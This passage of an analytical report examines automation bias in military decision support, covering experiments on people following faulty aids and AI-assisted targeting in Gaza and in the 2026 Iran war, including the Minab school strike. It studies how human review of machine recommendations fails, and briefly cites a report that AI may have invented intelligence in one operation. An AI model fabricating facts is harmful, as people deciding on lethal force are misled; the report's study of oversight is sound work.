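| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other figures in its column from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. On average they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

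Over all 100 events, the students with the aid got five more right than those without it, who did better only on the twelve events where the aid failed. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving their overall accuracy once it failed on roughly one event in five. The 1999 abstract nevertheless reported that the people without the aid did better, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the disparity as a warning about cockpit design.

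That calculation gives every mistake the same weight, but in air defence one missile fired at an airliner outweighs many correct identifications made slightly faster. A machine can raise a crew's average score and still cause more of the errors that kill people.

### Ranked recommendations for missiles

The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that commanders can redirect in flight. A strike might involve up to 128 of them, and when a new target appeared, someone would have to choose which one to send. Before the US Navy had any operators for this job, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend the missile (*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*).

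Sixty-four engineering students trained for an hour and a half. Each then made two decisions from a printed table of missiles and targets. One version of the table showed only which missiles could reach the new target and how much time remained to redirect each one. The other added circles, shaded from white to black, that ranked the candidates. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because of intelligence that the computer's formula left out.

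The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain suspected automation bias but acknowledged that their test did not establish cause and effect. Another possible explanation is that the students with the wrong ranking had a harder problem, because they had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh. But the decision times support the suspicion of bias. Students took no longer when the ranking was wrong, and a student who had noticed the conflict would probably have stopped to think.

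The designers dropped the ranking from the next prototype. The computer would still exclude missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, because that work is tedious and follows fixed rules, but the operator would choose among the rest without a recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain cite similar results from Sarter and Schroeder, who studied how pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Compared with having no advice, pilots did better when the advice was correct and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless the advice is perfectly reliable, a display should show the pilot what is happening rather than what to do.

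### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

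Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of a switch was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that more knowledge makes them careful again.

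The rise is better supported than the fall, because the figure for the most knowledgeable respondents rests on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale of AI background from 0 to 1. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, since it includes people who corrected a mistake on good advice as well as those who abandoned a right answer on bad advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated the two. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. For the easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to check the AI's advice, they used a statistical model to estimate how often people followed the advice when it was wrong. The estimated chance was 8.3 per cent for cadets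 and 18.2 per cent for the public.

Military education may explain the difference, but so might skill at the task. In practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who can recognise the aircraft need advice less. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but other differences between the groups could still have contributed to it, including the three years between the surveys.

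Kahn and colleagues also tried to measure algorithm aversion. People received correct advice and did not switch in about 45 per cent of trials, with almost no difference between cadets and the public. The researchers concede that this measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. More seriously, their total seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. They counted 1,592 trials, while 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, would have produced only about 1,560 in all. The 45 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that future officers reject good advice.

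Their combat example is also doubtful. They write that Aegis correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew of the Vincennes rejected that identification. Aegis had the right altitude but could not identify an aircraft's type.

### Advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested people who could not check the evidence again. In the first experiment, 135 participants flew a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, gave its opinion. Participants could change their answer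 before deciding whether to launch a missile.

The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. They had been right in 72.1 per cent of trials before hearing from the robot, but after it disagreed they were right in only 53.8 per cent. The researchers had reminded them at the start that mistakes could kill children, and participants reported taking the task seriously. The robot's physical presence made no difference.

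Whether this was "overtrust" depends on what the participants could have known. Nobody told them that the robot was guessing, and they never learned which answers were right. A participant who assumed that the robot was about as accurate as a person would have had no reason to prefer either answer when the two differed, and might sensibly have switched about half the time. The mistake was to assume this accuracy without evidence. Participants who switched had also been less confident in their first answer (49 on a scale of 100) than those who kept theirs (66).

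People seem more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Many participants questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others treated its advice as one input among several, and nobody reported following it blindly. An officer might therefore reject a computer's advice that an attack is justified, yet accept its identification of the people in a building as combatants, which may be just as decisive.

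However, what people write about a machine is an imperfect guide to how they use it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), which was not about military decisions, found that participants chose to verify the AI's work in 58.7 per cent of 392 trials, rejected its help in 29.1 per cent and delegated completely in 12.2 per cent. Even when they rated their trust as high, they kept control in 79 per cent of trials. This is encouraging, but verifying helps only if the person then finds the mistake.

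### What makes people check more carefully

A crew can become less watchful when its machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Experience has mixed effects. Wrong advice from a computer has made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow it. But one study of pilots found that the more experienced were more prone to omission errors. People can also pick up a faulty aid's mistakes by working with it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had used a biased AI to classify images kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. If that happens to weapons crews, switching to manual operation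 would not immediately restore their independent judgement.

The evidence that time pressure makes people rely too much on a machine is weaker than one might expect. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents switched only about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, found that people planning missile strikes used the automation more often when they were short of time, but found no significant change in how they solved the problem. Using a tool more often under pressure may be sensible, and it becomes a bias only when people stop checking results that they still have time to check.

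Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether holding airline-type pilots accountable would improve their performance in a simulator, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the results, so it is unclear whether feeling accountable made pilots more careful or whether careful pilots were more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared, much as crew members on the Vincennes remembered the airliner descending towards them when it had been climbing.

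Skitka tested four more remedies in a second experiment with 144 students:

| Remedy | Effect on following wrong instructions | Effect on missing unannounced events |
|---|---|---|
| Training about automation bias | Fell to 2.6 out of 6, from 3.8 with ordinary training | None |
| Training that students must verify every instruction | No significant effect | None |
| The word "Verify" beside each instruction | None | None |
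| A second crew member | None | None |

The training that worked told students about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students who received it followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed more than four in ten. The second person's failure is more worrying, because armed forces often rely on having a second person. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to do, just as a real co-pilot has other duties, and both students watched the same screen.

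Explaining a machine's answer can help people judge it or mislead them. Kahn and colleagues discuss a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs worked best when they got people to question an answer and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple, or too hard to follow, could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. An operator who reads a fluent reason for a classification may think he has checked the classification when he has only read more of the computer's output.

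Another approach is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn, Kahn and colleagues, and Holbrook and colleagues all did this, but none of them compared it with showing the advice first, so their results don't show how much it helps. Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The method does record what each person thought beforehand, so a commander could see how often the machine's advice changes people's minds and whether those changes are correct. It takes longer, though, because someone has to study every case as if there were no machine.

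In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic raises a deeper problem with improving displays. She imagines testers who distrust a targeting program whenever a correctly identified target is next to something resembling a school bus. The designers remove the distracting object from the display, and the testers then accept the program's answers. Accuracy improves in the tests, but the designers have also removed something that might one day give an operator good reason to hesitate. More frequent agreement between operator and machine is therefore not by itself a sign of better supervision. Her argument doesn't count against all display changes, since showing altitude on the Vincennes's large screens would have given officers more to check.

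### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a computer proposes N targets, of which a share f are false, and human reviewers catch a share d of the false ones. The number of false targets they let through is

N × f × (1 − d)

With 1,000 proposals and f = 10 per cent, there are 100 false targets. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of them let through 10, and those who catch 30 per cent let through 70. Skitka's students caught about 35 per cent of the wrong instructions in the first experiment. At that rate, about 65 false targets would get through.

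The number of proposals matters as much as the quality of review. If a computer proposes 1,000 targets and 10 per cent are wrong, 100 errors get through when nobody reviews them. If a faster computer proposes 10,000 targets with the same error rate, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors still let 100 through.

At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 proposals in 5.6 hours. At 20 minutes each, the work takes 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. To finish in one shift, a headquarters can use 42 reviewers, cut the number of proposals, or spend less time on each. Shorter reviews require neither more staff nor fewer proposals, and some disputed press reports describe reviews in Gaza that took only seconds.

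More time does not guarantee a better catch rate, however. Skitka's students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, which was enough, because those without the aid responded to nearly every one. Those with the aid missed far more. Twenty minutes helps a reviewer who consults a different source, as officers at Strategic Air Command did in 1980 when they compared NORAD's warning with the sensor data. But a reviewer who spends the time rereading the file the computer compiled may catch little more than in twenty seconds.

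How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers make the same mistakes. If two people review 100 false targets and each independently catches 30 per cent, 49 get past both. If they look at the same evidence and are fooled by the same things, 70 may still get through.

The catch rate also leaves out the valid proposals that reviewers reject, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. If reviewers wrongly reject a share r of the valid proposals, they lose N × (1 − f) × r targets, which is 180 when r is 20 per cent. Wrongly rejecting a planned strike on a building may only delay it while someone looks for more evidence, but wrongly rejecting a missile heading towards a ship as a target could mean the loss of the ship. A force should therefore accept more wrong rejections in planned strikes than in missile defence, and should not set the same required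 rate of agreement with the machine for both.

### From students to trained crews

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public with at most an hour or two of training, and their mistakes harmed no one. A missile crew has practised for months and has far more reason to care. The cadets' results suggest that such differences can matter. But the cadets, who were about 23 on average and took a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, were still in a very different position from officers on duty in a command post.

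Trained people are also prone to automation bias. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study found it in two-person crews of pilots. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from aviation that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users. Weapons crews therefore seem likely to show the same bias as the students, but the students' percentages should not be applied to them.

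In one respect, the experiments may overstate how well people would catch a machine's mistakes in service. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was wrong about half the time. A fielded system would fail much less often, and people tend to be less watchful when failures are rare. The aircraft and robot experiments also tested only how people respond to wrong advice. An air defence crew must also notice threats that the computer has not flagged, and none of Skitka's remedies made people miss fewer unflagged events.

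Above all, the participants decided for themselves whether to follow the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's commanders write procedures telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from those commanders, not from a bias in the person at the screen. Hawley found that Patriot crews had learned in drills to act on the symbol, so a test of each operator's bias could have missed much of what went wrong in 2003.

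## Computer-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

An air defence computer processes radar data on whatever is flying within range. The targeting software that Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used in Iran searches stored data for people and buildings to attack. The people who review the results usually don't face an incoming weapon, so their commanders decide how much time they have.

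The age of the data also changes the reviewer's job. An officer in a SAGE centre looked at a radar picture that was a few seconds old, and the next sweep might correct any error. Someone who opens a file on a building sees what an analyst recorded earlier. If the building's use has since changed, the file stays wrong until somebody checks the building again.

### From stored data to a strike

Armed forces publish few details of how this software works, and one of the clearest accounts is fictional. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, follows an imaginary army watching a town in a neighbouring country. Airwars says advanced armies already use the technology in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

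The army's software compares satellite images and flags twelve sites with unusual activity in a month. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go. The army tracks every phone that enters the site. A program translates a text message sent from one of the phones, and the words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst on duty cannot read the dialect and the translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to rely on the program's translation.

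A decision support system then matches the phone to a thirty-year-old man called Christo. The army has scored residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and treats anyone who scores 7 or above as a member. Christo scores 7. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind the score, which includes social media posts, phone contacts and camera sightings near a base. The analyst confirms the score after reading only part of the evidence, because there is no time to read it all. A commander signs off and sends a drone. The drone's software labels some objects as crates and the people loading them into trucks as men of military age, and the analyst concludes that they are moving weapons. An urgent recommendation to strike follows.

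People make every decision in this story, but the software affects how long they have. The analyst gets only three minutes because the translation has led the army to consider the threat imminent. A bad translation would therefore supply false evidence and take away the time to check it.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. About 20 per cent of Christo's Instagram followers and 30 per cent of his Facebook contacts belong to the opposing army. If a quarter of the young men in his town have joined that army, most of his neighbours would have similar percentages among their contacts. The analyst would need to know the percentages for an ordinary resident to interpret Christo's.

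Airwars wrote the story as a criticism and put nearly every possible weakness into one case. The story is useful for identifying where errors can enter, but not for estimating how often they occur.

### A tempo that commanders choose

In air defence, the target's speed and distance set the time for a decision. A building has no speed, so the time depends on the size of the list and the number of people reviewing it:

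t = R × h / N

The average reviewer time per target is Rh/N, where R is the number of reviewers, h is the hours each works, and N is the number of targets. With 50 reviewers working eight hours on 1,000 targets, each target gets 24 minutes. If the commander wants 2,000 targets by the same evening, each gets 12 minutes. The commander can restore the 24 minutes by doubling the staff or taking a second day. The attacking side chooses all three quantities, whereas the captain of the Vincennes could not control the speed of the approaching airliner.

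Armies sometimes have good military reasons to hurry. A rocket launcher can drive away, and an enemy commander can leave a house. On the first day of a war, an attacker who hits a thousand places at once gives the enemy less chance to hide equipment or hit back. But most buildings will still be there the next day, and an army that chooses when to attack can do much of the checking beforehand.

According to The Conversation, the head of an important Israeli intelligence unit published a book, *The Human–Machine Team*, under a pseudonym. In a passage reposted by Progressive Hub, he complains of a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them. Software can speed up the finding without harming anyone's judgement. But when it finds more targets, people have more to approve, so an army must either add reviewers or spend less time on each target. Approval is also supposed to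 hold some targets back, which someone who wants more targets can easily see as a bottleneck even when the reviewer is just being careful.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Most of what is publicly known about Israel's target lists comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets that work together. They first described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that proposes buildings as targets. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". According to Common Dreams, the Gospel generates dozens of targets in a single day, and a headline in The Conversation puts the figure at 100.

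In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender, which proposes people as targets. *‘Lavender’*, his article in +972 Magazine, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. As Fortune (2024) summarises their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, depending on how many characteristics they shared with militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

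The dataset also included some civil defence workers, such as rescue crews. If Lavender was trained on data that mixed these workers with fighters, it would tend to give high scores to other people who lived and worked like the civil defence workers. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families.

The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking the raw intelligence or the reasons each person was listed. Longreads (2024) quotes one officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and who said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

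| Claim | Who made it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel proposes dozens of buildings in a day | +972 Magazine and Local Call | How many the army attacked |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Unnamed intelligence officers | How many the army approved and attacked |
| About 10 per cent of its choices were errors | Unnamed intelligence officers | Who measured this, and what they counted as an error |
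| Review took about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer, about the officer's own work | How typical this was, and for how long |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the Israeli military confirmed its intelligence officers used AI in Gaza, but said that the output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. Nover reports in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. A second-hand summary, Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, adds that the military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before each strike.

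The first part of the reply is consistent with what the officers said, because a person who spends 20 seconds on advice is still being advised and still makes the decision. The claim of careful review contradicts the officers. The denial about identifying terrorists also contradicts them, unless the military means only that a person makes the final identification.

Fortune could not verify the officers' statements. The statements deserve some weight because the officers were describing conduct of their own that did not make them look good. But six accounts cannot establish how a whole army behaved, and the most damaging claims concern the early part of the war. Records of how long reviewers kept each file open would settle much of the dispute, but only the Israeli military could release them.

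### What the reported figures would mean

The formula N × f × (1 − d) gives a rough estimate of how many errors survive review. If 37,000 people were on the list and 10 per cent did not belong there, 3,700 names were wrong. A reviewer who checks only that the target is a man catches only the women listed by mistake. This check would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 if women made up a tenth of the wrong names, and it would remove none if all the wrong names were men.

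The "10 per cent" figure probably means that about one name in ten on the list was wrong. If the system was instead wrong about one in ten of everyone it scored, it would have misjudged some 200,000 of Gaza's roughly two million people, over five times the number on the list. Somebody also had to decide what counted as wrong. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. If the army counted some of those people as correctly marked, the share who were not fighters was higher than 10 per cent.

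None of these figures is a count of deaths. The army may have attacked only some of the people on the list, and an attack on a family home could kill relatives whether or not Lavender had classified the target correctly.

Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, it takes 12,333 hours, or 1,542 shifts, which 40 reviewers could complete in 39 days. That would be far too slow for air defence, but the war in Gaza had already lasted about six months when the Lavender investigation appeared. According to Fortune's summary, the officers explained that the list was very long and most of the people on it were of little importance. On this account, the army had time for a longer review but did not think these targets were important enough to justify one.

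Reviewing the Gospel's targets would take even fewer people. A hundred buildings a day at 20 minutes each take 33 hours, so five reviewers could check them in one shift. Finding out who is inside a building may take much longer, but even at two hours per building the army would need only 25 reviewers.

Somebody also had to choose the score above which a person became a target. Suppose that lowering this threshold from 90 to 80 adds 10,000 names, 2,000 of them wrongly (these numbers are invented). Whoever lowers it affects more lives than any reviewer, much as an Aegis captain does by setting a rule for automatic fire. A reviewer who sees one name at a time cannot tell that the threshold has changed.

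### The Maven Smart System

The American equivalent, Maven, combines more kinds of work in one program. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes it as a flagship project that the Defense Department started in 2017. Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video, which helps military commands find them and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

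The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the version that planners use. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that it combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike in minutes by clicking, dragging and dropping, a task that used to take hours or days. The system also uses large language models, which are programs that process and write text, such as Anthropic's Claude.

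On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. Senior American officials quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven therefore takes part in every stage of automation except the action itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of information while people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

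American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This is the rate of attack and does not measure how long anyone spent on each decision. A target may have been on a list for months before it was hit, so the rate alone does not prove that the review was hasty.

### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it during morning lessons. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, report at least 157 dead, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. Other counts range from just over 150 to more than 170. It was the deadliest American targeting error of the century by number of children killed, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school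 strike past November midterms*.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps runs. According to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The school also had its own website.

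On the day of the strike, American intelligence databases still listed the site as a Guard facility, which had been out of date for roughly ten years, possibly longer. An analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. According to Bloomberg's reconstruction, which The New Indian Express summarises, the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

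Officers at Central Command then produced coordinates from the old data, apparently without comparing it with recent images, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. The New York Times (2026) reports that officers are expected to update old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with material from the agency that handles satellite imagery. The newspaper also notes that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain why nobody had corrected the entry.

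Three people told CNN in July that officials had ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays their account, the alerts were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*, another summary of the CNN report, says officials added the targets to a strike list shortly before the attack despite messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted".

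More time with the same file would not have saved the school. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. If every document in the file describes a naval base, a reviewer can read it for 20 seconds or 20 minutes and reach the same conclusion, so the catch rate, d, is close to zero in both cases. A recent satellite image would have been an independent check, like the sensor data that let officers dismiss NORAD's false warning in June 1980.

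Such a check is slow, but there was probably time for it. If comparing old and new images takes two hours per target, 50 analysts can check 1,000 targets in a working week. If only a fifth of the files are old enough to need checking, they can finish in a day. The United States helped choose when the war would start, so it could have done this work first. However, officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time available to finalise targets. They also pointed to cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians.

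### An inquiry that nobody has published

The Pentagon began a formal investigation in March 2026. On 11 March, The New York Times reported preliminary findings that the United States was at fault and had probably used outdated data. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, writes that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school. Woodcock and Dorsey note that the Defense Department had still issued no official statement by mid-July.

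The report was still unpublished in mid-October. Officials told Bloomberg it had been all but complete for several months, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. According to The Straits Times, which carried Bloomberg's story, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished.

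Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes from leaks. The claim that the data was outdated is well supported, because several news organisations have reported it separately and satellite images confirm that the site had changed. The evidence about the software is much weaker.

### What part the software played

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on AI, and on Maven in particular, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They said the staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it evidently gave no warning that stopped the strike. If the officials are right, the staff made an omission error, as Skitka's students did.

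Palantir told Bloomberg that other people are responsible for the data and for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software. The company has an interest in saying this, but its statement and the officials' account could both be true, because staff can rely on a program to do something that its makers never designed it to do.

The CNN report is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's, because in one account people trusted software that gave no warning and in the other they ignored its warnings. Both could be right if the alerts came from a different program, or if they warned that many files were old without identifying a problem with this one. Different officers may also have handled the target at different stages. The unpublished inquiry may well contain the answer.

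EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports a stronger claim, which it attributes to Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The summaries of Bloomberg's investigation in Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express do not mention this, so the claim needs better evidence. The New Indian Express also stresses that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. EconoTimes quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a person made the final decision, but this is his opinion and not a finding.

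The idea that a chatbot chose the target has even less support. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, reports that a program like Claude apparently played no decisive part, contrary to widespread early stories.

Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI, which is fair for the faulty record, since people failed to update or check it. But if Bloomberg's officials are right, people skipped the check partly because they thought a machine would do it, so blaming only people or only AI ignores how each affected the other. On the public evidence, a human error entered the database years before the war, and neither the staff nor the software caught it. There is no reliable public evidence that software picked the school or mistook it for a base.

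The source of the error does not settle who was responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the findings could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake", because the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions.

### Approval and authentication

On 16 September 2026, two days before Bloomberg published its investigation, critics of AI targeting testified at a congressional hearing in Washington. They argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

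The witnesses' concern about speed is well founded, but the Minab case suggests that approving a target should be distinguished from authenticating it. An officer can approve a target in seconds, while authenticating it means finding out whether the file is accurate. A rule requiring an image from the past month for every target might have saved the school, even if final approval took only a few seconds. Requiring officers to spend at least ten minutes on each target would not have helped if they had spent that time on the old record.

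US Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the evidence of what had happened. Their letter, described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data at Minab. It also cited a report about an aborted military operation in which AI may have invented information that then appeared in American intelligence. Gulf News notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

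The two reports describe different problems. If software invents a fact, someone may catch it by asking for the original source. At Minab the original source existed but was wrong, so a reviewer who traced the record back would have found a genuine intelligence entry.

Another senator said there was no reason to believe that AI had been involved in targeting anywhere in the war, but that she needed to know for a fact (Mehr News Agency, *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*). Officials have described using Maven in the campaign, so her first statement does not hold for the war as a whole. Her demand for proof is more reasonable for a particular strike. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what members should ask the Defense Department about AI in targeting and the department's protections for civilians.

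### The case for the software

Minab also provides one of the better arguments for systems like Maven, which are meant to bring scattered information together. Somebody had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note was in a system that did not feed the targeting database. A planner who had seen that note beside the old entry would have had a reason to look again. Before such systems, the planner would have had to know that the note existed and whom to ask for it.

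Software can also record which evidence an officer opened, how long the officer looked at it, and who dismissed a warning. Fogarty's investigators had no such record for the captain's console on the Vincennes. A full log of the Minab target would help resolve the conflict between the CNN and Bloomberg accounts, and similar logs in Israel could confirm or refute the claim about 20 seconds. But the benefit depends on who may read the logs, and so far neither military has let the public read any.

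A program can also help with legal review by blocking a target from moving forward until a lawyer has approved it, and by showing the lawyer the same images and files that the planners used. These features make it harder to skip a step in a hurry. They are less useful for catching a mistake in the file, because a lawyer who reads that a building is a military headquarters will assess the attack on that basis.

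In response to the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A source in Bloomberg's investigation said Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

Whether this makes strikes safer depends on how the staff use the tool. Suppose that 10 files in 1,000 describe a building whose use has changed. Officers who check every file with moderate care catch 5 of them and miss 5. Now suppose a tool flags 8 of the 10, along with 50 files that are still accurate. If the officers examine the 58 flagged files closely and approve the rest without checking them, they miss only 2 outdated files. But if the tool flags only 3 of the 10 and the officers work the same way, they miss 7, which is more than they missed without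 the tool.

The tool would also have to check a file against new information, such as recent images, which may show a playground. A tool that only checked whether the documents in a file agreed with one another would have approved the Minab entry if its documents all agreed, as they may have. Staff who expected Maven to warn them before the strike may expect the same of the new tools, so someone has to test which errors the tools catch and tell the officers who use them.

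### Three of ten posts

The Defense Department calls its approach to that kind of work Responsible AI. In its 14 October 2026 review of the programme, GAO describes it as a way to make AI safe and trustworthy while speeding up its adoption. A 2022 plan set out 64 pieces of work, including tools and procedures for each stage of a system's life. GAO found that the office in charge had problems with collaboration and staffing.

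Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) gives the report's figures. The office's Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 pieces of work were still incomplete in April. A council meant to bring different parts of the department together to solve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four organisations said they had difficulties in that period that more collaboration might have eased.

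The department was expanding its use of AI during this time. It had 378 uses of AI in February, by its own count, and a strategy issued in January required it to become an "AI first" force. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said the requirements for their projects did not match the department's Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten selected cases cannot give a reliable rate for all 378. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles come from a memo and are not binding rules.

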